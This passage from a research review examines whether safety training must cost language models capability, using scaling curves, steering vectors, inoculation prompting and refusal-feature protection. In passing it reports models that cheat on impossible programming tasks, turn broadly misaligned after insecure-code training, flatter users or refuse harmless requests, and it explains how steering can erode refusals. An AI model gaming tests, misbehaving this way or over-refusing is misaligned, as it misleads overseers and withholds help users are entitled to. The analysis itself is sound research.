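The QLoRA model trained on rewritten examples is the clearest counterexample. It has as many parameters as s1.1-7B, but it averages 59.2% on reasoning against 57.8%, and gives harmful answers to 4.7% of BeaverTails prompts against 55.1%. It scored 0.6 and 0.5 points lower on two of the four reasoning tests. If the result holds up, it refutes the claim that a model of this size must lose average reasoning ability to become this safe, as these tests measure the two traits. The experiment would be worth repeating with several seeds, especially given the strange result of the companion run. A higher limit on answer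 length would also help, because the tests cut off each chain of thought and answer at 5,000 tokens, which may understate the starting model's ability.

The sequential pipeline was a simplification. According to the DeepSeek-R1 report, which inspired it, DeepSeek intended its second stage of RL to make the model more helpful and harmless while also refining its reasoning. Both Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues left safety training with RL to future work. The most direct test would start from s1.1-7B and, in a single stage, reward it for solving problems, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

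The remaining conflict may be between safety and answering harmless requests. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues had their agents spend a week trying to fix ten alignment failures at once in GLM-4-32B. Fixing one failure did not seem to interfere much with fixing the others, and 116 of 340 submissions improved all ten. The best submission without a significant rise in refusals of harmless requests scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0 but refused too much. In a similar search with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the four submissions with the highest safety scores refused too much and also got worse at school mathematics. Chen and colleagues say that 21.6 is only where the search stopped, and that a method that scores higher without extra refusals may well exist.

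## Repeating the experiment across model sizes

If improving one trait still weakens the other after every change to the data and training method that an investigator has tried, the model may be too small to do both things well. Repeating the experiment on models of several sizes tests this. A conflict caused by limited capacity should shrink as the models grow, but one built into the definitions of the traits should not. If helpfulness means doing whatever the user asks, refusing to explain how to build a bomb reduces helpfulness by the same amount whether the model has a billion parameters or a trillion.

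| Cause of the loss | Expected trend as models grow |
|---|---|
| Conflicting definitions | No change |
| Statistical limit | No change while the input stays the same |
| Too small a model | Shrinks towards zero |
| Training data or method | May shrink, stay the same or grow |
| Faulty scoring | May shrink, stay the same or grow |

A shrinking loss therefore fits limited capacity without proving it, because a flawed recipe may also do less harm to a larger network.

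In machine translation, for example, when one model learns to translate many languages, training on one language pair can make it worse at another. *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (2022) found that a standard model with 176 million parameters had this problem much less than smaller ones, and that in still larger models the language pairs helped each other. Researchers had designed special training methods to reduce the conflict, sometimes demonstrating them only on small models. The paper questions whether those methods are necessary.

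### Fitting a curve with a floor

To estimate whether a tax would disappear in a large enough model, an investigator can fit the formula

*tax* = *floor* + *a* × *N*^(−*b*),

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. The floor is the tax that remains however large the model gets, *a* is the removable part at 1 billion parameters, and *b* sets how quickly that part shrinks.

Suppose the tax is 10 points at 1 billion parameters, 6 at 8 billion and 4 at 64 billion. The formula fits exactly with a floor of 2, because the part above the floor halves at each step, from 8 to 4 to 2. If the last tax is 3.6 instead of 4, the formula fits with a floor of 0, and each step multiplies the whole tax by 0.6. If it is 4.4, the floor is about 3.3. A change of 0.4 points in one measurement can determine whether the tax seems to vanish.

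When each size is the same multiple of the one before, the floor is

(*t*₁*t*₃ − *t*₂²) / (*t*₁ + *t*₃ − 2*t*₂),

where *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ are the three taxes. Near the values in the example, a small error in the second or third tax moves the floor by four times as much. The choice of sizes affects how much these errors matter:

| Sizes tested (billions) | Standard error of the floor if each tax has a standard error of 1 point |
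|---|---|
| 1, 8, 64 | 5.7 points |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 4.4 points |
| 1, 8, 64, 512 | 2.5 points |

Adding one much larger model improves the estimate of the floor more than adding four models within the original range. With only the three original sizes, estimating the floor to within about a point would require measuring each tax with a standard error of 0.09 points. If training changes the result on 20% of questions, that takes about 250,000 paired questions per size, before allowing for differences between training seeds.

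With only three sizes, the investigator also can't tell if the formula is wrong, since a curve with three adjustable numbers can usually pass through all three points. A fourth size allows a basic check, which is to fit the curve without the largest model and see whether it predicts that model's tax. More sizes make the check better.

A power law with no floor is easier to estimate, but it still needs precise measurements. Jeremy Canale calculates in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* that to estimate the exponent to within 0.1 from seven model sizes spread over a hundredfold range, the measurements must scatter around the curve by no more than about 16%.

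### Floors that come from the recipe

A positive floor doesn't prove that a conflict is intrinsic, because the same recipe may cause the same avoidable damage at every size. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, found such a floor. They fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 types of text, such as emails and computer code, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting their original pretraining text. The rise in loss followed

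*E* + *A* × *D*^β / [(1 + *Bp*)*N*]^α.

*D* is the amount of fine-tuning text, *p* is the share of pretraining text mixed into the fine-tuning data, and the other letters are constants fitted for each type of text. The exponent α ranged from 0.32 to 0.81, so forgetting decreased as model size increased in every case. The floor *E* was always about 0.05 or 0.06.

The team had expected no floor. They traced it to their raising the learning rate for fine-tuning after it had fallen very low at the end of pretraining. Raising the rate undoes some of the benefit of ending pretraining at a low one, even if the model trains only on its original pretraining text. A different learning-rate schedule might therefore remove the floor.

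The same formula shows that a loss that shrinks as models grow can still be avoidable in a small model. For computer code, *B* is 1,512 and α is 0.61. Mixing in 1% of pretraining text cuts the removable part of the loss by a factor of about 5.5, the same reduction as making the model 16 times larger. An investigator who varied only model size would have blamed limited capacity for damage that a small change to the data could mostly prevent.

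When fitted to models of up to 334 million parameters, the curves also predicted the pretraining loss of the two largest models fairly well, with an average error of 0.83%. But that is a percentage of the total loss. If the loss is 3, the error is about 0.025, which is half the height of the floor. The curves could therefore predict total loss well and still estimate the floor poorly.

### Early evidence from Anthropic

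Askell and colleagues tested seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, with and without a 4,600-word prompt containing sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt lowered the scores of the smaller models but raised those of the two largest, which had 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly, by nearly the same amount at every size. That consistency isn't enough to show that the two traits conflict by definition, because nothing in the definition of politeness prevents a model from predicting a word.

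The RLHF results of Bai and colleagues followed a similar pattern on an average of seven tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. Without worked examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the accuracy of small models and raised that of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. With worked examples, the two large models scored about the same before and after RLHF. Some of their gain may therefore have come from understanding better what each question required, which worked examples also help with.

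Limited capacity is only one explanation for the small models' losses. Bai and colleagues mention another possible cause. They had collected the preference data from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the responses probably resembled the large models' writing more than the small models'. An investigator could separate the two explanations by collecting preferences over each model's own responses. The test format also mattered, because listing the possible answers in the question tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

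"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" reports that reward models trained only on helpfulness data did far worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and the reverse was also true. This suggests that the two sets of labels often favour opposite kinds of response. But larger models had less difficulty learning both traits together. Giving harmlessness ten times as much weight in training reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% in a 52-billion-parameter one. The larger models may have been better at recognising which requests were harmful, and so which trait should decide the score.

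The benefit of size is less consistent in recent models. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) adapted seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, ranging from 4 to 80 billion parameters, to legal and medical work and tested them for losses in general abilities. All the models had the same training settings. Most losses showed no consistent relationship with size, although smaller models lost more of their ability to cite the right source. The model family mattered more. After supervised fine-tuning on legal data, Gemma's answers became 39% less wordy, compared with 3% for Qwen's.

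### Recipes that change with size

Finished models of different sizes usually differ in training recipe too. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) measured how much more often models refused sensitive questions than ordinary ones. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between this gap and size was only 0.17, and the paper concluded that the recipe, not the size, drives refusals. Within two model families, the gap grew with each successive stage of training after SFT, which is good evidence that recipes matter. But with only 17 models, the data are compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6, and differences between recipes could hide an effect of size, so the result is weak evidence that size doesn't matter.

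Even a planned series of experiments can have this problem. Canale reanalysed data from another group, which had trained Pythia text classifiers of eight sizes to resist adversarial attacks. To keep total compute similar across sizes, the group gave the smallest models 60 rounds of training and the largest 5. The compute needed to bring the attack success rate down to 10% grew roughly as *N*^0.60. Smaller models also faced attacks that strengthened more slowly, which probably inflated the compute they needed and made the exponent too low. Only the four smallest models had the same number of rounds. Their exponent was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show how the compute needed depends on model size.

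Tuning the recipe separately at each size is fairer than using identical settings, provided each size gets the same number of attempts and the settings are reported. A learning rate that suits a small model may damage a large one, and the best data mixture can also change with size. Larger models are also often pretrained on more text. Bethune and colleagues gave their largest model about 20 times as much as their smallest, so their curves show the combined effect of size and data.

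Models of different sizes, like different training methods, should be compared at an equal gain in the wanted trait. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) varied how many weights were fine-tuned. Models forgot more when more weights were trained, but mainly because they learned the new task better. At the same loss on the new task, they forgot nearly the same amount.

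### Effort to reach a safety target

In October 2026, Canale reported a different kind of size experiment, which measured how much training a model needs to reach a fixed safety target. The effort is modelled as

*effort* = *a* × *N*^α.

If the budget is proportional to model size, the effort takes up a shrinking share of it as models grow when α is below 1, and a growing share when α is above 1.

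The experiment used Qwen2.5 base models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. At every size, Canale used QLoRA with the same settings and counted the examples needed to reach each target. A run succeeded only if the model still met the target at the next checkpoint and its MMLU score stayed within 2 points of where it began. The exponents below are for compute, which for a given number of examples is proportional to model size. The intervals allow for five analyses at once:

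| Trait | Target | Exponent α | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | At most 10% false answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Stated dispositions | At most 5% risky answers, such as seeking power | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Sycophancy | At most 55% agreement with the user's view | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |

The largest model is 144 times the size of the smallest. An exponent of 0.48 means it needs about 11 times as much compute to correct its stated dispositions, but only a thirteenth as many examples. For sycophancy, the interval includes exponents above and below 1, so the result is undetermined.

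The sycophancy results also show why the largest model needs more than one seed. The only planned run at 72 billion parameters reached the target at the end of training, which suggested that correction became much harder at that size. Two extra runs reached it after 128 to 256 examples, about as many as the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models needed. Including them lowered the exponent to 0.83.

The truthfulness result depends heavily on the target. Before any correction, false answers fell from 53% in the smallest model to 12% in the largest, so the largest began almost at the 10% target. When Canale set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09, measured in a comparable way, to 0.57. The exponent for dispositions hardly changed under a similar test.

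The advantage of size may also shrink among the largest models. When fitted only to models with at least 7 billion parameters, the exponents were 0.63 for truthfulness and 0.59 for dispositions. A repeat with five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, again gave exponents below 1 for both traits. But the disposition result depended on the smallest model. Without it, the exponent was 0.85 and its interval included 1.

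The effort needed to reach a target is different from the capability lost in reaching it. Suppose one model needs 100 examples to become safe and loses 5 points on reasoning, while another needs 10,000 examples and loses nothing. The first takes less effort to correct but loses more capability. Leike's essay classes effort as a development tax and lost capability as a performance tax. An exponent describing how effort scales with model size therefore cannot show whether the performance tax shrinks as models grow.

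The 2-point limit on MMLU provides a little evidence about capability. The 0.5-billion-parameter model lost ability during correction, and met the target within the limit in only one of its six runs for truthfulness and dispositions. This is consistent with a shortage of capacity, but the result comes from one recipe with one set of settings. To measure the tax itself, an investigator would train every size to the same safety target and fit a curve to the capability each lost.

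### Benchmarks that are too easy or too hard

A test that large models find easy can make a constant tax seem to vanish. Suppose safety training cuts the odds of a correct answer by 40% at every size:

| Parameters (billions) | Score before | Score after | Tax (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 37.5% | 12.5 |
| 8 | 95.0% | 91.9% | 3.1 |
| 64 | 99.0% | 98.3% | 0.7 |

The largest model's error rate has risen by about two-thirds, from 1% to 1.7%, even though fitting the curve to these taxes gives a floor just below zero, which would imply no tax for a large enough model. On a harder test, where the largest model's score started at 50%, the same proportional cut in its odds of a correct answer would lower that score by 12.5 points.

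A test that is too hard has the opposite effect. With four possible answers to each question, guessing scores 25%. A small model that scores 27% can lose only about 2 points before it does no better than guessing, so the tax may seem to grow with size because larger models start with higher scores and can lose more points.

The best remedy is a test, or a set of tests of graded difficulty, on which every model starts well above chance and well below a perfect score. Another is to convert the loss into training compute, as Canale proposes. If a safety-trained model scores the same as an ordinary model from the same family trained with 20% less compute, its tax is 20% of its compute. This puts models of different sizes on a common scale, but it also requires a test that can distinguish the models. The conversion must allow negative values, because training can improve capability, as it did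 for the largest models of Bai and colleagues.

### When size moves the front without removing the trade-off

Larger models can do better on both traits and still have to trade one against the other. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found this pattern in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They wanted models whose workings people could understand, so they trained networks on Python code with most of the weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each part of the network had few connections to trace.

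To measure interpretability, the team took 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance at a set level, then counted the remaining connections. They treated models with fewer remaining connections as more interpretable. They measured capability by how well the whole network predicted code.

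With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the models more interpretable but less capable. Networks with more total weights achieved better combinations of the two traits. Enlarging the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both traits, because training had more places to put the same number of connections. At the same level of capability, a sparse model needed about a sixteenth as many connections per task as an ordinary dense one.

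A larger sparse model can therefore meet a pair of targets that a smaller one can't, so those targets don't conflict at every size. The trade-off remains, since making the model still more interpretable lowered its capability at each size tested. A claim about models of a given size also needs a definition of size (total or nonzero weights), because two networks with the same number of nonzero weights can have very different totals and therefore different fronts.

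The comparison is less favourable for compute, since sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much to train and use as dense models of similar capability. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge. The front may therefore stop improving at model sizes well below those of today's leading models.

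### Dividing scores by model width

In May 2026, Adil Amin's *Lying Is Just a Phase* claimed that the tax is "a projection artifact" that appears only when people ignore a model's width, the number of values the network uses to represent each token. Across eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, scores on HellaSwag and TruthfulQA correlated at −0.989. When Amin divided both scores by the model's width, the correlation became +0.963. The sign also flipped in four other model families.

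The division can produce this result by itself. Take three invented models whose truthfulness falls exactly as fast as their reasoning improves:

| Width | Truthfulness, reasoning | After dividing by width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| 2 | 50, 50 | 25, 25 |
| 4 | 40, 60 | 10, 15 |

The original scores have a correlation of −1. After the division, both sets of scores fall as width rises and the correlation is +0.99, though no model has become more truthful or better at reasoning. The correlation after the division is above 0.9 however the three reasoning scores are assigned to the models, so it is almost no evidence of how the traits are related.

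Amin acknowledges that dividing by a shared, growing number can create a spurious positive correlation. As independent support, the paper reports that a wider output layer made the internal patterns for reasoning and truthfulness more alike in one Pythia model. Greater similarity inside the network does not show that the model's answers became more accurate on both tests.

The original correlation of −0.989 shows only that larger Pythia models did better on HellaSwag and worse on TruthfulQA. This could happen if larger models learned more of the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests, so the correlation doesn't measure an alignment tax either.

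Width could still matter. To test this directly, researchers could train several networks with the same number of parameters on the same data, some wide with few layers and others narrow with many. Each would then get the same truthfulness training, tuned separately for each shape. If the wide networks lost less reasoning ability for the same gain in truthfulness, measured in ordinary scores, greater width would be a real way to reduce that loss.

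## Testing whether the traits are tied together inside the model

Two traits can also move together because the network represents them together. If a model has learned from text in which warm characters usually agree with people's mistakes, training that strengthens either warmth or agreement may strengthen the other. This can happen even though an assistant can be warm without agreeing. An investigator can look for this link in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and then intervene to see whether one trait can change without the other.

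### Finding a trait's direction

At each layer, a language model holds a list of thousands of numbers for every token. If we treat the list as a point in a space with that many dimensions, a trait often corresponds roughly to a direction. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues automated a way of finding these directions, which they called persona vectors. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used the method for ten personality traits:

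1. An AI model writes five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. It also writes 40 questions likely to bring the trait out.
2. The model under study answers half the questions under both kinds of prompt. The other half are for checking the result.
3. The investigator averages the activations from the answers that show the trait, does the same for the answers that don't, and subtracts the second average from the first.

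Steering then adds a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes. On a scale from 0 to 100, adding the "careless" vector at single strength raised carelessness from 2.8 to 83.8. Some vectors had much less effect. Adding the "self-interested" vector at double strength raised that trait only from 7.7 to 20.8, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the model's safety training. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between the size of the gap between the two averages and how well steering worked.

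### The geometry of overlap

Let *u* be the direction for warmth and *v* the direction for sycophancy, each with a length of 1. Their cosine measures how far they overlap, from 0 for perpendicular directions to 1 for identical ones. If it is 0.6, moving the activations one unit along *u* also moves them 0.6 units along *v*. Subtracting the shared part gives

*u*′ = *u* − 0.6*v*,

which has a length of √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. Moving along *u*′ leaves the position along *v* unchanged, much as projection removed the conflicting part of a gradient. A step of length 1.25 in this direction still moves the activations one full unit along *u*.

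Separation gets harder as the overlap grows. At a cosine of 0.95, the remaining part has a length of only 0.31, and the same progress along *u* takes a step of length 3.2. A step that large may push the activations outside the range in which the network works properly. The shared part may also be useful. When *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) made all its personality directions perpendicular, steering became much less effective, so its final method separated only the pairs with a cosine above 0.5.

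Some overlap may arise because the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. In a plane, for example, only two directions can be perpendicular to each other, and three evenly spaced ones must have cosines of −0.5 with each other. A wider network might represent the two traits separately.

### Why overlap alone proves little

Two directions can overlap because both contain a third feature. Suppose the warm examples and the sycophantic examples are all more informal than the answers they are compared with. Each direction might then be the sum of a part specific to its trait and a shared informality part of the same length. If these three parts are perpendicular to each other, the cosine between the two directions is 0.5, even though warmth and sycophancy share nothing except informality.

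The cosine also depends on which direction the investigator finds. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five traits in two models and found that geometrically different vectors had equivalent effects on behaviour. Two vectors that make a model equally warm could therefore have different cosines with a sycophancy vector.

Even a real overlap between two traits in one model doesn't show that they must overlap in every model, because a different training method can rearrange the geometry of the activations. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with six preference-training methods, then tested how well a linear classifier could tell preferred answers from rejected ones by their activations. KTO and GRPO made the answers easier to separate, while DPO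 and ORPO made them harder to separate in the Llama and Qwen models.

### Creating a link on purpose

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that training data can tie traits together. They invented characters with two unrelated behaviours. One, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. They first trained models on 1,000 documents about a character, mixed with ordinary web text, and then on 1,000 questions with answers that showed only one of the two behaviours.

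After both stages, the models also showed the second, unwanted behaviour in 23% to 93% of test answers, depending on the character and the model. Neither stage alone produced it. The effect was specific to the behaviour in the documents. When the second stage taught a similar one instead, such as another style of explaining science, the unwanted behaviour appeared in at most 10% of answers.

Two traits could also become linked through a third. Some documents paired Ducky's science style with discouraging friendships, and others paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky. Training on the science style alone then led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of test answers, although no document mentioned both. An investigator who searched only for documents containing both traits would have missed the cause.

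These links are artifacts of the study's own training, since a model that had not seen the documents went through the same second stage and learned the duck style without the unwanted advice. Links that arise by accident in pretraining may be older and more widespread, and the study doesn't show how easily a developer could avoid them.

### Steering during training

An investigator can use a persona vector to try to break a link between two traits. One way is to subtract the unwanted trait's vector whenever the finished model writes. Another, called preventative steering, is to add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. The vector already supplies the unwanted trait during training, so the weights don't need to change as much to produce it.

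Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared the two on a model learning new facts. Such training can also teach a model to state things it doesn't know. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its original training data ended, each phrased in 20 ways. Its accuracy on those facts rose from about 6% to 93%, and it hallucinated more. They then adjusted each kind of steering until hallucination returned to its original level:

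| Method | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| No steering | 93% |
| Steering the finished model | 37% |
| Steering during training | 79% |

The 42-point gap between the two steered models was avoidable, because they hallucinated about equally. Steering during training also preserved scores on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, while steering the finished model lowered them. It is unclear whether the remaining 14-point loss was avoidable too.

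Preserving MMLU scores doesn't mean that nothing else changed. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that encourages hallucination, with and without preventative steering. They then measured how often the models fulfilled harmful requests from a test called HarmBench:

| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled, no steering | Harmful requests fulfilled, strongest steering | Hallucination, strongest steering |
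|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

A vector meant to prevent hallucination changed refusals far more than hallucination. Most of the drop in harmful answers came at moderate steering strengths, where all three models still hallucinated in more than 96% of cases. This suggests a link between the traits, but the hallucination data had probably eroded refusals by itself, since Llama fulfilled only 8% of the harmful requests after similar training on sycophantic data. Steering may simply have reduced how much the models learned from harmful text. Repeating the training with a random vector of the same length would test this explanation.

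Preventing sycophancy had smaller and less consistent side effects. In Qwen2.5-14B, harmfulness on StrongREJECT fell from 67% to 61%, but the model fulfilled 59% of unsafe XSTest requests, up from 42%. Each result comes from a single run. MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength varied, so a developer who checked only capabilities would have missed these changes.

### Naming the unwanted trait in the training prompt

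Inoculation prompting works on a similar principle but uses words instead of a vector. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then removes it when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) by training GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to do both, even on unrelated questions. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English and still often used capitals. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without the capitals.

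The method also worked on a more serious problem, emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in many other ways. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, although the model still learned to write insecure code. A control prompt with nearly the same wording as another successful prompt, but no mention of flawed code, gave no protection, so the effect depends on what the prompt describes.

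Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training changes the model less. Wichers and colleagues model this idea mathematically in a separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). As a simplified example, suppose a wanted and an unwanted trait both start at 0, the training data shows both at full strength, 1, and the prompt alone raises the unwanted one to 0.8. Training then has to add 1 to the wanted trait but only 0.2 to the unwanted one. If 90% of each change remains when the prompt is removed, the model ends up with 0.9 of the wanted trait and 0.18 of the unwanted one. Consistent with this, prompts that brought out the unwanted trait more strongly before training suppressed it better afterwards.

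The method has side effects. In GPT-4.1, the instruction to speak Spanish also weakened the learning of capitals, though it didn't in Qwen2.5-7B. More seriously, *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompts that resemble the training instruction, or even negate it, can bring the unwanted trait back. The traits may therefore look separate under an ordinary prompt even though the model still has the unwanted one.

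Inoculation prompting also requires a prompt that can produce the unwanted trait. Riché and colleagues trained a model on French text written in a cipher, hoping to teach it French but not the cipher. No prompt could make the untrained model use the cipher, and inoculation prompting failed to stop the model from learning it. They then replaced the prompt with an adapter, a set of LoRA weights already trained to produce the unwanted trait, which they kept fixed during the main training and removed afterwards. All three versions of this method taught the model French without reliably teaching it the cipher. An investigator who had tried only prompts might have concluded that the two skills were inseparable.

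Across nine such experiments, the adapters gave better average trade-offs than four other methods, but the confidence intervals were too wide to show by how much. Methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly also tended to keep less of the wanted one.

### Separating refusal from hallucination

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, studied a link between refusing harmful requests and giving false answers. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on wrong answers while allowing only a rank-1 change, which gave them a single direction for hallucination. Steering the original model away from it had these effects:

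| Steering strength | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

To find the cause, the team switched off the model's attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens) one at a time. Some heads that supported false answers also supported refusals. Disabling the top 20 shared heads made the model much more likely to answer harmful requests. This shows that refusal depends on those heads, but not that the overlap caused the trade-off. A useful control would be to disable 20 heads that support only refusal, since that might weaken refusal just as much.

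The team then tried to separate the two functions. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. From the shared heads, they kept the features connected with refusal and discarded those that also tracked hallucination. During later fine-tuning on commonsense questions, they removed the part of each update that would have altered the refusal features. They also repeated the training with 10% harmful examples mixed in:

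| Training | Clean data: average on seven tests, AdvBench harmful answers | With harmful examples: average, AdvBench harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2%, 0.8% | Not applicable |
| LoRA | 76.4%, 2.9% | 75.4%, 55.2% |
| Refusal features protected | 75.1%, 0.6% | 73.6%, 4.0% |

When the training data included harmful examples, protecting refusal lowered average accuracy by less than 2 points and prevented most of the harmful answers. Most of the safety lost with LoRA was therefore avoidable. The comparison with full fine-tuning is less reliable. The paper reports a gain of 19 points over full fine-tuning on clean data, but the seven scores it lists for the fully fine-tuned model average 68.7%, not the stated 56.2%, so the gain is about 6 points.

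The new method also used 200 harmful prompts that plain LoRA did not. Another method, SAP, used the same prompts and was about as safe on the mixed data, but it scored 9 points lower on the seven tests. The prompts alone therefore don't explain the result. Testing a version that protects all the features of the shared heads, without sorting them first, would show whether the autoencoder was necessary.

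More importantly, this experiment taught the model commonsense reasoning and did not repeat the experiment that had revealed the trade-off. On clean data, the protected model scored only 1.7 points higher than the original on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Nobody has yet shown that it can make the much larger gain in truthfulness that steering produces and still refuse harmful requests.

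### Similar gains with different shifts in other values

If an internal link rigidly tied two traits together, raising one by a given amount would have the same effect on the other, whatever the method. *Value Alignment Tax* offers a way to check this using only a model's answers. For each pair among ten broad values, such as security, power and tradition, the study correlated the shifts in a model's ratings across samples. It then combined the correlations into one index of how much the values moved together.

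These are some of its results for Qwen3-4B when the aim was to reduce the weight the model gave to power:

| Intervention | Gain on the target | Index of joint movement |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with eight examples | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| DPO, fifth of six checkpoints | 0.105 | 0.134 |
| DPO, last checkpoint | 0.109 | 0.158 |
| SFT, checkpoint with the largest gain | 0.029 | 0.112 |

The first three gains are similar, but values moved together more after DPO than after prompting, and more at the end of DPO than slightly earlier. This is evidence against a rigid link. SFT's low index is weak evidence because its gain was so small. The paper's text reports a higher gain for SFT, but its results contradict this.

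Conformity, tradition and security often moved with other values, whichever value the intervention targeted, much as psychological theories of human values would suggest. That may reflect a stable link, perhaps learned from human writing. The index also doesn't distinguish helpful shifts from harmful ones. Under the published formula, it could never fall below 1, because every value correlates perfectly with itself, so the reported figures must be scaled some other way. They are useful for comparing interventions but don't measure how strong the links are.

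### When one good trait brings others with it

Traits can also be linked in a helpful way, so that training one improves another. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (OpenAI, 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested whether rewarding some beneficial traits would improve others. They replaced 5% of a model's RL data with conversations that rewarded 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A control model had the same amount of training on standard data alone.

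The treated model did better on 44 of 53 separately built tests of alignment and benefit, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points. After correction for multiple testing, 30 of the improvements and three declines were statistically significant. In a stricter experiment, the special conversations were all about health, and the resulting model did better than the control on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

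Another control used the same conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness and following instructions. It produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, while rewarding the beneficial traits improved seven. The improvements therefore depended on what was rewarded, not just on the conversations.

The treated model lost no measured capability. It scored 4.7 points higher on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 points higher on a software engineering test. But it refused more often, with refusals in everyday conversations rising from 1.5% to 2.7%. Refusals don't explain all the gains, since the treated model also did better on 19 of 20 tests counting only questions both models answered.

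The team measured answers rather than activations, so these results don't show that the traits share a direction inside the model. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that very different-looking tests may all depend on something like honesty. If so, the tests partly measure the same trait, and training for it would improve scores on all of them.

### Interpreting success and failure

An intervention that changes one trait by the intended amount and leaves the other at its target refutes the claim that they conflict at those levels. Adding a fixed vector at one layer is equivalent to changing a few thousand constants in a network with billions of weights, so the comparison is still fair. The investigator should also test other traits for side effects, try prompts that might bring the unwanted trait back, and repeat the intervention with a random direction. If the random direction works equally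 well, the supposed trait direction was not what separated the two traits.

An attempt to separate two traits may fail only because the investigator chose the wrong layer, steered too hard, or looked for a linear direction where the network uses something more complicated. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found no separate set of directions for safety in either weights or activations, and concluded that safety is entangled with general learning. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) argues that safety features can be separated once a sparse autoencoder has decomposed the activations. Both could be right, because features that overlap in the original activations may be separable in the autoencoder's larger set of features.

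Even a perfect tool could show only that two traits are inseparable in the model being studied. If every attempt to separate them fails, the next step is to train another model on data that never tied them together.
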